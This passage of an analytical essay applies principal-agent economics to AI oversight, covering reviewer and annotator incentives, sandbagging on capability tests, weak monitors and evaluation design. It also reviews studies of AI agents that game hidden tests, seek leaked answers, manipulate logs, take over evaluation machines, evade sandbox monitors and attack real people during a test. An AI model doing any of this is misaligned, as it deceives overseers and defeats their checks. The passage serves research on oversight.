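Yin and colleagues propose planting errors for the reviewer to find. On a random share ρ of tasks, which they call sentinel tasks, the firm shows the reviewer a wrong AI answer to a question whose correct answer it knows. It pays a bonus only when the reviewer corrects one of these errors.

In the earlier example, suppose the firm plants an error in one task in ten and pays 10 for each one corrected. Checking then earns the reviewer 1 per task on average, which just covers the cost. The firm pays about 1 per task whether the AI errs 20% of the time or 0.1%. This saves money because a careless reviewer never earns the bonus for planted errors, whereas a bonus for accuracy would pay that reviewer on 99 tasks out of 100 if the AI's error rate were 1%.

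The remedy also works when effort is a matter of degree. Let a be the reviewer's effort, measured as the probability of correcting an error, and let its cost be ca²/2 as in the basic model. With a bonus of b for each planted error corrected, the reviewer chooses

a = ρb/c

Here ρb has the same role as beta. With c = 1, ρ = 10% and b = 8, the reviewer catches 80% of errors. The firm pays an average of 0.64 per task, half to cover the reviewer's effort and half as rent.

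David Rahman reached a similar conclusion about monitors in general in 2012. He showed that a principal can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging violations to see whether the monitor reports them. Planted errors also let the firm measure directly how many errors its reviewers catch.

The method depends on reviewers not recognising the planted errors. A firm can alter correct AI answers, which is easy to do on a large scale but may produce errors that look artificial. It can also reuse real mistakes that reviewers corrected in the past, which look natural but are in limited supply. The planted errors needn't be perfectly disguised, because a larger bonus can compensate. If a reviewer thinks an ordinary task has an 8% chance of containing a planted error when the true figure is 10%, the firm can restore the incentive by raising the bonus by a quarter. But if reviewers can always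 recognise the planted errors, they have no reason to check anything else.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on collecting labels for statistical estimates, where the firm also chooses which items to send to reviewers. They used survey data on approval of messages from Joe Biden and Donald Trump after the 2020 election, and data on protein structure. Their method reached a given precision with about 80% less money on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data.

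The reviewers in these tests were simulated and responded to bonuses according to the formula. In a further test, they made only 25% to 75% of the effort the firm expected, and the method still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives. This suggests the scheme still works when the firm misjudges how strongly people respond to bonuses. Simulations can't show whether real reviewers would keep looking for planted errors week after week.

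### Raters who can't be wrong

Planting errors to check whether an overseer is careful works only when there is a correct answer to compare with. Much of the human feedback used to train language models has no correct answer, because annotators say which of two responses they prefer, and careful people may disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats these annotators as agents. Each annotator considers some share of the comparisons carefully and picks at random on the rest. The company can't observe this share. It also can't infer much about one annotator from the finished model, because the model is trained on data from many people and other sources.

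The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the two agree. If q measures how well the check distinguishes care from guessing, the agreement rate is

(1 + qa)/2

Suppose careful people, including experts, split 70 to 30 on every pair. A careful annotator then agrees with the expert 58% of the time and an annotator who guesses agrees 50% of the time, so q is 0.16. A company needs many comparisons to detect such a small difference.

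Liu and colleagues calculated how many comparisons it takes to judge an annotator on four real preference datasets. On three of them, even an ideal test with access to the whole population's preferences would need between 100 and 500 comparisons to reach reasonable confidence. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to redo a large part of the work, and somebody would then have to assess the expert. The fourth dataset required far fewer comparisons because most pairs had a clear winner.

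They propose showing annotators some pairs twice and checking whether their answers match. Differences of taste between people then no longer matter. If a careful annotator repeats the earlier choice 90% of the time, q is 0.8. With that q, one repeated pair from someone who considers 80% of pairs carefully provides as much information as about 42 comparisons with the expert in the 70-to-30 example.

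The company still has to decide how pay depends on the agreement rate. Many companies pay a fixed bonus for passing a quality check. Liu and colleagues compare this with pay that rises linearly with the agreement rate, assuming that annotators are risk-averse. With n checked pairs, the company's shortfall from the first best shrinks in proportion to 1/n under linear pay, and no other contract makes it shrink at a faster rate. Under a pass-or-fail bonus, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 to 400 checked pairs cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its size under linear pay and to about 44% under the bonus.

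The basic model gives the same rate for linear pay, because the shortfall is about v²rσ²/2 when the noise σ² is small, and σ² is proportional to 1/n. The bonus does worse because it gives annotators little reason to take more care than they need to pass. They settle slightly above the pass mark, where they can still lose the bonus through bad luck, and the company has to compensate them for that risk. Earlier work by Frick and colleagues found that a pass-or-fail bonus was the best design, but it assumed that agents choose from a limited number of effort levels. Under that assumption, the company can set the pass mark between two levels, and the chance of an unlucky failure quickly becomes negligible as n grows.

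Both contracts assume that a careless annotator guesses at random. Someone who knew about the repeated pairs could instead always choose the longer response, which takes almost no effort and gives the same answer every time. The company would pay this person the maximum for choices that don't depend on the quality of the responses. It could detect this with expert comparisons on pairs in which the longer response is clearly worse. A few would be enough, because experts and careful annotators nearly always agree on such pairs.

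## What changes when the AI is more capable than its overseer?

In the models so far, the principal can't see what the agent does but knows what it can do. A firm that pays an engineer to read its coding agent's programs also assumes that the engineer can understand them. Both assumptions become less reliable as AI improves. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow, and so will have to rely on AI to review other AI (*Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, BetaKit interview, October 2026).

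### An agent that can hide its ability

Bergemann and colleagues study a human who knows neither what the agent wants nor what it can do. In their main examples, the right action is a number that only the agent can see. It is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 (the paper uses a scale from 0 to 1). The human's loss is the square of the gap between the agent's action and the right one, so an error of 20 is four times as bad as an error of 10. The agent would like to exceed the right action by an amount b, called its bias.

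Suppose b is 30. If the agent can choose any action, it always overshoots by 30, and the human loses 900. Ignoring the agent and always choosing 50 would be slightly better, with an average loss of 833. But the human can do better by setting a cap on the action, which could represent a spending limit or a limit on the agent's tools. The best cap is 100 − b, or 70, which reduces the average loss to 540. This cap binds whenever the right action is above 40, and in those cases the right action averages 70.

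If the human doesn't know b, they can test the agent before setting the cap. In this model, capability is the highest action the agent can take. The agent can deliberately underperform on the test but can't score above its capability, so its score is a lower bound on that capability. The agent can therefore choose among the caps attached to all the scores it can reach, and an agent biased upwards chooses the loosest. It will show its full ability only if a higher score never brings a tighter cap.

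Whether the human can accept that restriction depends on how bias changes with capability. Suppose half of all models are weak and can reach at most 90, while the other half are strong and can reach at most 100.

| Case | Weak model's bias | Strong model's bias | Ideal cap for weak | Ideal cap for strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger models are less biased | 30 | 10 | 70 | 90 |
| Stronger models are more biased | 10 | 30 | 90 | 70 |

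If stronger models are less biased, the strong model gains nothing from sandbagging, because failing the test would lower its cap from 90 to 70. The weak model would also do better with a cap of 90, but it can't pass the test. The human's average loss is 313, the same as with full information.

If stronger models are more biased, the strong model deliberately fails the test to get the looser cap. This makes evaluation useless, so both models have to get the same cap. The best single cap is about 78, which gives an average loss of 332, not much worse than 313. With no cap the loss would be 403, so in this example most of the benefit comes from having a cap at all. Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of models. They also show that if bias peaks at intermediate capability, the human should give models in that middle range a common cap and relax it for models that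 prove to be more capable.

The favourable result requires the human to know how bias varies with capability. A human who wrongly thought that stronger models were less biased would offer caps of 70 and 90, and the most biased models would choose the looser cap. The average loss would be 393, so not testing would have been better.

Bergemann and colleagues quote the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which all make deployment depend on evaluated capability and demand stricter safeguards as dangerous capabilities increase. This gives models an incentive to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. Giving the most capable models the most freedom would remove that incentive, but it would be reckless if those models are also the most dangerous. Developing tests that a model can't fail on purpose therefore seems more promising. The paper mentions research on adding a little random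 noise to a model, which may expose some hidden ability.

### Aligning an agent or understanding it

A developer can reduce the agent's bias or try to find out what the bias is. Bergemann and colleagues examine this choice for agents that are all fully capable. Any such agent can claim any bias, so asking about it is useless and, under their conditions, a single cap is best. Interpretability, as they define it, is higher when the human's beliefs about the bias are less spread out.

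They conclude that alignment and interpretability are complements, but this depends on their definition of interpretability. Suppose an agent's bias is equally likely to be 10 above or 10 below its average. Making the agent more interpretable, in their sense, means replacing it with one whose bias is certain to be the average. But a researcher who studies a model normally finds out which bias it has. The next table shows how much the human's loss falls from replacing the agent and from finding out its bias.

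| Average bias | Gain if the bias is certain to be average | Gain from learning the actual bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68 | 8 |
| 20 | 39 | 19 |
| 35 | −6 | 34 |

As the paper says, the middle column falls as the average bias rises. It even becomes negative, because a cap restrains the worse agent while the human still benefits from the better one. The last column rises with the average bias. If interpretability means learning a given AI's goals, then in this principal-agent model it is a substitute for alignment, and developers whose AIs are badly aligned benefit most from it.

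### A weak monitor for a strong agent

The human can also hand the job of oversight to a second AI, which is weaker but easier to trust. In the version that Bergemann and colleagues study, this monitor doesn't know the right action but can see the strong agent's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor also has a bias of its own. The human's loss then depends on what the monitor has the power to do. These are the figures for a monitor with a bias of 10:

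| Monitor's power | Loss if the agent is unbiased | Loss if the agent's bias is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent or impose an action of 50 | 0 | 900 |
| Choose which actions to permit | 27 | 633 |
| Choose the agent's reward | 100 | 100 |

A monitor with a bias of 10 that can only approve or reject lets through an agent with a bias of 30, because their biases differ by only 20. If the monitor sets permissions, it caps that agent at 90, although the human would prefer 70, and it forbids an unbiased agent from going below 20. If it controls the reward, it makes every agent overshoot by 10. The human should give a more biased monitor less power. For this monitor, the human should grant only the power to approve if the chance that the agent is biased is below about 9%, the power to set permissions if it is between about 9% and 12%, and control of the reward if it is higher.

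The human can do better than all three by letting the monitor choose only from a fixed menu of reward schedules. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a suitable menu brings the human's loss to zero, even if the human knows only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

Each schedule on the menu corresponds to one possible report from the monitor about the agent's bias. If the monitor reports 30, the agent's reward falls by 60 for each unit increase in its action between 0 and 100, which exactly cancels a bias of 30. The schedule forbids everything outside that range except two extreme actions. If the monitor's bias is at most 10 in either direction, 160 and −60 are extreme enough. The rewards for these two actions are set so that the agent jumps to 160 whenever its remaining bias would otherwise take it above 100, and to −60 whenever it would otherwise go below 0.

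If the monitor reports honestly, no bias remains and the agent takes the right action. But the monitor would like the agent to overshoot by 10. If it reports a bias of 20 when the true bias is 30, the agent overshoots by 10 nine times out of ten. Whenever the right action is above 90, however, the agent would like to exceed 100 and jumps to 160. The monitor's average loss is therefore 303 if it misreports and 100 if it tells the truth, so it tells the truth.

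This needs strong assumptions. The human must commit to the menu in advance, lose nothing by giving rewards, and be able to forbid an action completely, which the model represents as a reward of minus infinity. The agent must respond to its reward exactly as the theory predicts, and the monitor must see the agent's bias without error. The monitor must also care only about the action taken, which rules out a side deal with the agent.

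Errors by the monitor seem the most serious of these problems. If the monitor honestly misjudges the bias by 5, the agent takes an extreme action 5% of the time, and the human's average loss is 219. With free choice of the reward, the average loss would be 125 for the same error, if it were equally likely in either direction. The menu keeps the monitor honest by leaving a very bad action available, and few developers would want to leave such an action available to a powerful system.

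Bergemann and colleagues also consider two strong agents whose rewards depend on each other's actions. If the human knows that the agents' biases are opposite but not how large they are, the gap between their actions reveals both biases, and the reward can correct for them. With biases of 30 and −30, the scheme can reduce the errors to 3 in each direction, or to any smaller figure. But if both agents overshoot by 30, their actions match and the scheme corrects nothing. This is a concern for models that have learned from similar data.

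### Do tools outrun evaluation?

An overseer can also fall behind because the agent can do too many different things. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang argue that this happens as agents acquire tools, such as a browser, a database or a payment system. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, because the agent can use both correctly and still pass the wrong output from one to the other. If all pairs interact, T tools give

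T + T(T − 1)/2 dimensions

Ten tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. If the developer adds five checks per tool, each covering one dimension, coverage falls from 91% to 10%. Wang and Huang prove that coverage tends to zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They expect this to be normal, because each new tool costs about as much to connect as the last one but more to test against all the existing tools.

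The proof requires only that a constant share of tool pairs interact. With a share of 10%, 100 tools give 595 dimensions, and five checks per tool still cover 84% of them. Coverage falls to 10% at about 1,000 tools. The result no longer holds if each tool interacts with only a limited number of others. If that number is eight, there are five dimensions per tool however many tools there are, so five checks per tool always cover them all. Wang and Huang rule out tools that don't interact at all, arguing that combining them would be pointless, but this doesn't rule out tools that each interact with only a few others.

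Counting every dimension equally is also questionable. Suppose a tenth of the 5,050 dimensions account for 90% of the true value, because the agent uses a few combinations constantly and most hardly ever. A developer who aims 500 checks at the important dimensions covers about 89% of the value while checking only 10% of the dimensions. Weights based on normal use could also mislead, since a rare combination, such as the one that connects private files to outgoing email, may do great damage. But a developer has to estimate these weights anyway to decide what to test.

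Wang and Huang acknowledge that the number of dimensions depends on how the analyst divides up quality, but reply that their results hold as long as the evaluation misses something. That is true of their main proposition, that the agent neglects what the evaluation misses. But their result about tools concerns a ratio, which changes if the analyst splits one dimension into three. They also reject a single test of the whole task because they object to single scores. That objection fails if the score has the right weights, so a realistic whole-task test could cover many interactions at once.

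The paper also claims that reward hacking becomes more severe without bound as tools multiply. The proof shows only that coverage falls. Take the earlier example in which each measured dimension earns a reward equal to its true value, but with many more dimensions. The agent then delivers these shares of the achievable value:

| Share of dimensions measured | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
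| 91% | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| 10% | 32% | 58% | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 77% | 99.5% |

An agent without intrinsic motivation gets steadily worse as the evaluation covers less of its work. The agent in the paper is assumed to have some, so it recovers once the evaluation covers almost nothing, because few rewards are left to draw its effort away from unevaluated work. In this example, the agent's motivation matters more than the number of its tools.

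As a direct test, Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more tools and measuring whether the aspects of its work that nobody evaluates get worse.

### From gaming a measure to degrading it

So far, the agent has taken the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will start to weaken the evaluation itself. They call gaming within a fixed evaluation the Goodhart regime and degrading the evaluation the Campbell regime, after two scholars who described these problems in social policy. The agent could degrade the evaluation by producing work that is harder to assess, without tampering with the evaluator's code. Some of this might happen without any strategy, because more capable agents produce longer and more complicated work.

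Their first conjecture is that the agent puts all its resources into the task below some threshold of capability, and diverts some to degrading the evaluation above it. For example, suppose the agent has a fixed budget of computation, and its score and the true value of its work both equal the square root of what it spends on the task. It can also spend 10 units on confusing the evaluator, which adds one point to its score. With a budget of 16, this would lower the score from honest work from 4 to about 2.4, a loss of more than one point, so the agent doesn't do it. With a budget of 100, that score would fall only from 10 to about 9.5, so the agent does. The threshold is a budget of 30.25, where the score from honest work would fall by exactly one point, from 5.5 to 4.5.

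The second conjecture is that greater capability can make the principal worse off, which Wang and Huang call a capability trap. In the example, the true value of the work drops from 5.5 to 4.5 as the budget passes the threshold and doesn't return to 5.5 until the budget reaches 40.25.

Wang and Huang acknowledge that neither conjecture has been proved. They argue that honest work has diminishing returns, so the agent eventually gains more by degrading the evaluation, but they haven't shown that this transition happens in general or that it happens only once. The result depends on how much of its budget the agent must use to confuse the evaluator. If that takes a fifth of the budget instead of a fixed 10 units, the pattern reverses, and the agent confuses the evaluator only when its budget is below about 90. Overseers who become harder to fool as agents improve could therefore prevent the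 transition.

Wang and Huang see the threshold as an economic version of the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong. In their version, the agent's goals stay the same, and only the relative returns to honest work and manipulation change.

At least one incident has gone further than the paper's definition of the Campbell regime. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe AI agents that took over the computers running their own evaluation while OpenAI was testing them. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that, according to Christiano, the agents did this to get a good score and also manipulated logs. A single incident shows that agents can attack an evaluation, but not that they start doing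 so at a threshold.

### Does agency theory predict bounded losses?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, pointed out that economists haven't found that clever agents are dangerous to employ, as one might expect if capable agents can do all this. He was responding to *What failure looks like* (2019), in which Christiano described two ways society could lose control of AI. In one, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of complaints, and these gradually replace what people really want. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake and eventually escape control.

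Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that the fear of worse agency failures from more capable AI doesn't fit the large literature on agency. When agents do twice as much, their rents and the principal's losses plausibly also roughly double, which still leaves the principal better off. Economists have found many things that make agency harder, including hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can coordinate, but greater intelligence isn't among them. They usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest rents. Hanson also doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers would be worse off with more capable ones.

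The basic model with limited liability supports the point about scale, since halving the effort cost c from 1 to 0.5 doubles the principal's payoff from 25 to 50 and the agent's rent from 12.5 to 25. But the principal in that model knows every action the agent can take and can decline to hire it, so the principal never expects to lose by delegating, however capable the agent is.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, object to using the theory as reassurance about AI accidents. The danger is that the principal doesn't know about some catastrophic action the AI could take, and most models assume away this ignorance. Carlier and Davidson consulted the economist Daniel Garrett about an AI rewarded for reducing carbon dioxide. If the principal doesn't realise that a chemical reaction could reduce carbon dioxide and also kill everyone,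 the contract may reward the AI for triggering it. Garrett suggested that economists rarely study such cases because the conclusion follows so immediately from assuming that the principal is unaware of the action.

Carlier and Davidson give several other reasons why the findings may not carry over to AI. Despite an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. They also call the models brittle, because small changes in the assumptions can change the best contract completely. Most models assume that somebody will enforce the contract, which fails if the agent is too powerful to punish. Carlier and Davidson consider this less of a problem, since people who couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems would soon stop using them. A reader replied that this assumes people can learn from their mistakes, and that people might continue using the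 systems if the early losses were small.

Carlier and Davidson think Hanson misread Christiano's scenario, though they concede that the original wording was easy to misread. Christiano told them that the scenario doesn't require unusually high rents. In it, AI systems earn ordinary rents, grow rich and later compete with people for influence, perhaps violently. Christiano compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer unless it leads to conflict. On this account, the main loss comes after the delegated work is over, and agency theory doesn't cover what agents do with their wealth.

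However, ordinary rents may not be enough for this. In the limited-liability example, the principal keeps 25 and the agent 12.5, so if both save everything and earn the same return, the agent ends up with a third of the new wealth. It gets more than half only if the principal saves less than half of its share, or if the agent invests better. The AI also has to be able to own assets, and a model that only receives training rewards can't.

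In the comments, Hanson said his claim was that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied, not that the literature is strong evidence against high rents. He added that calling the models brittle and limited is a generic complaint, because people can say of any theory that its assumptions are unproven and its conclusions sensitive to them. Carlier and Davidson answered that their objection was more specific, because the existing models describe different situations from the ones people fear.

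Hanson is right that brittleness alone is a weak objection, and the objection applies equally to anyone who cites the theory as a warning. But we can conclude little from the lack of a finding about intelligence. If every model assumes a perfectly rational agent, no model can compare a clever agent with a less clever one, as a commenter on Stuart Armstrong's reply to Hanson pointed out.

Armstrong's reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), argues that economists find modest losses because they study agents whom courts and rivals can punish. It takes up the example of the child monarch and lists real cases. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, removed him after 36 days. Another commenter objected that such a list is selective. Showing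 that a gap in ability matters would require comparing how often advisers depose children with how often they depose adults.

The newer theory also suggests that what matters most is whether the human can enforce limits on the agent. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the agent can be far more capable than the human, but the human never has to lose more than 833 because it can always forbid every action except 50. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, nobody can stop a robot that optimises an incomplete goal, and the harm can grow without limit. Rauba and colleagues may be right that economists had already defined much of what AI researchers call scheming, but those definitions don't establish whether the principal will still be able to forbid the agent's actions.

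Christiano's position in November 2026 rests on the possibility that people won't be able to oversee AI that is more capable than they are. In the lectures that Christiano and Wiblin published, Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would decide what happens and even a president couldn't stop them. Christiano would put the chance at about 50% if developers built AI as fast as they could, but hopes it will be much lower in practice. Christiano stresses that these figures are personal judgements. They also vary, and Infobae reports that Christiano's September estimates were 4% within one year and 15% within three.

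The argument has also moved away from rents. Christiano now emphasises that training produces models that want high scores, that they increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. According to BetaKit's report on the second lecture, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything. None of this requires AI systems to save up wealth first, so Hanson's point about scale hardly weakens the argument.

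Hanson also argued, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk because people would know more about the problem later. This argument is much weaker now that researchers can study the systems in question.

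## Do AI systems respond to measurement and incentives as the models predict?

Principal-agent models predict that an agent will put more effort into the work the principal measures and less into the work nobody measures. They also predict that the agent will work harder when promised more pay, and that its choices will be consistent enough for a utility function to describe them. Researchers have tested all of these predictions on AI systems. They have found good evidence that measurement affects where AI systems put their effort, but very little that promised pay has any effect.

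### Effort follows the score

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked one feature at a time. A hidden set of tests combined the same features, as real users would. For a database program, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might do both in one query. The specification required such combinations, so a program that met it should pass both sets of tests.

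The agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests and much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. The gap tended to widen with the length of the program. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, though the relationship is loose (R² = 0.21).

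The several-task model predicts this result, because the visible tests give no weight to how features work together. But the gap would look the same if the agents had tried to make the features work together and failed. Weaker models had larger gaps, so ability probably explains part of it. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in training, warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't in itself evidence of reward hacking. A lack of time can't explain the gap, because extra rounds of improvement didn't reliably close it and in several settings made the worst cases worse.

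SpecBench also bears indirectly on Wang and Huang's prediction in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that giving an agent more tools makes unmeasured quality worse. Interactions between parts multiply as a program grows, much as they do when an agent gets more tools. But Zhao and colleagues varied program length, not the number of tools, so SpecBench isn't the direct test that Wang and Huang suggested.

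Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, compared two kinds of task. In 18 narrow tasks, the agent had to produce something a program could test, such as faster code. The other 20 were open-ended research projects, in which an agent can make claims that leave little trace in its code. The instructions neither suggested gaming nor forbade it. Across 17 models, agents gamed 30.5% of their attempts at the research projects and 2.9% at the narrow tasks. Every model gamed at least three tasks, and the task explained much more of the variation in gaming than the model did. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two kinds of task differ in more than how well the score captures the goal, but a tenfold difference is hard to dismiss.

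Agents should also game more when honest work is harder, since gaming then saves them more effort. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested this with nine coding models and 20 difficult repairs to large open-source projects. Gui recorded whether the models looked for the finished repair instead of working it out. They couldn't have found it, because Gui had removed it and cut off the internet. Nearly every model looked anyway, mostly on the hardest problems and typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Some of these searches may be innocent, because Gui's most serious category includes searching through installed software, which an engineer might do for good reasons.

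Gui attributes this shortcut to training environments that accidentally gave the models access to the answers. That fits the view that beta acts on the training process and produces habits that persist afterward. But Gui didn't train any models, so the experiment can't confirm where the habit came from.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, put a folder containing the solution and the tests into the agent's workspace and automatically logged any access to it, so they didn't have to judge the agents' intentions. The five agents they tested used the folder more often on harder tasks. Half of the first uses came in the first quarter of the run, whereas Huang and colleagues found that gaming typically became visible about 71% of the way through. An agent that games only when honest work takes too much effort should do so late. The early uses look more like an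 agent exploring its workspace and taking what it finds.

How often AI agents game their tests varies widely by benchmark. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. The models gamed between 78% and 100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and only gaming can pass them, but at most 2% on *EvilGenie* (2025).

It is also unclear whether more capable agents game more. In cybersecurity tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), every model tried to break the rules in some runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend with capability and suggests that the details of training matter more. *EvilGenie* found that gaming declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, though on a fixed set of problems. Even if the rate of gaming stays constant, the damage can grow as agents become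 more capable. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into AISI's evaluation system from an outside service.

### Flattery and length

Outside coding, the usual examples are flattery and long-windedness, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* explains both with its distortion index. Raters struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasant mistake, so their ratings give too much weight to how satisfied the user feels. They also tend to rate longer answers higher, even if the developer wants short ones. The explanation is plausible, but Wang and Huang chose behaviours that were already well known, so explaining them is a weak test of the model.

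Prasann Singhal and colleagues provide better evidence on length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), they reported that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the gains from training on human preferences. If so, much of what the human ratings rewarded was length.

The closest thing to an experiment on flattery was unplanned. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In terms of the principal-agent model, OpenAI had changed g, the weights in the score, and GPT-4o's behaviour moved in the direction the theory predicts. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody can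 say how much the new reward contributed.

### When the agent suspects a test

Wang and Huang's method of estimating γ compares the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. With the earlier values (v = 10, c = 1, β = 5 and γ = 0.4), the agent exerts four units of effort without a reward, so a developer who knows v and c can work out γ.

This works only if the agent believes that nobody is measuring it. Suppose it thinks there is a probability q that a supposedly unmeasured task counts after all. Its effort is then (qβ + γv)/c, and the developer infers

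inferred γ = γ + qβ/v

| Agent's estimate of the chance that it is being measured (q) | Inferred gamma if the true value is 0 | Inferred gamma if the true value is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

An agent that has no motivation of its own but is 90% sure it is being watched looks better motivated than an agent that has some motivation of its own (a gamma of 0.4) but knows it is not being watched.

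Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure measures how often the possibility came up, not how likely the model thought it was, so it isn't an estimate of q. But the comparison needs cases in which the model clearly took the situation for ordinary work, and a rate this high leaves researchers with almost none.

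A model could suspect a test and still behave as usual. Anthropic looked for internal signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying almost nothing about whether these choices became better or worse, or by how much.

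One small experiment measures the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one artificial environment and the one sentence that had looked most telling in earlier tests. Still, the result matches the formula's prediction for a rise in q. Fable 5.2 also hardly ever cheated in most of peralice's other artificial traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task that had unintended, exploitable flaws.

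Researchers can't rely on the model's written reasoning to show when it suspects a test. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes without writing down any working, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The previous best was problems that would take them about 6 minutes. Such a model can presumably also recognise a test without writing that down. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

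*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In one exercise, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Because the models were asked to escape, these figures measure ability, not inclination. Most economic models of inspection let the principal choose the probability of detection, but in this exercise it fell as the agents improved.

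In the formula, suspecting a test can only make the agent look better than it is, so the inferred gamma is an upper limit. Bad behaviour is therefore more informative than good behaviour, because an agent that cheats while it suspects a test would presumably behave no better without that suspicion.

But an agent might also misbehave because it thinks nothing in the test is real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that the people were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people, so belief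 in a simulation can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Does promising a reward change anything?

Experimenters can't pay a language model cash the way Gneezy and Rustichini paid their students, so they usually promise payment in the prompt and see whether the output improves.

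Early work tested for conflicts of interest, not the effect of pay. In 2023, Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a simple online shopping task and found that both overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 responded more than GPT-4 to changes in who knew what, the opposite of what we would expect if newer models behaved more like the agents in economics. In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues tried tips and threats on difficult exam questions. Neither generally affected accuracy significantly, although changes in wording could greatly raise or lower accuracy on individual questions.

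Su detected no effect from describing incentives to models. The test used 60 office tasks with answers a program could check, such as finding a common slot in several calendars. Half of the runs included a message that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on success. The success rate was 90% without this message and 87% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). However, the models already solved nearly all the tasks except the 15 on scheduling, where they succeeded 60% of the time without the message and 53% with it. With so few tasks that could reveal a difference, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

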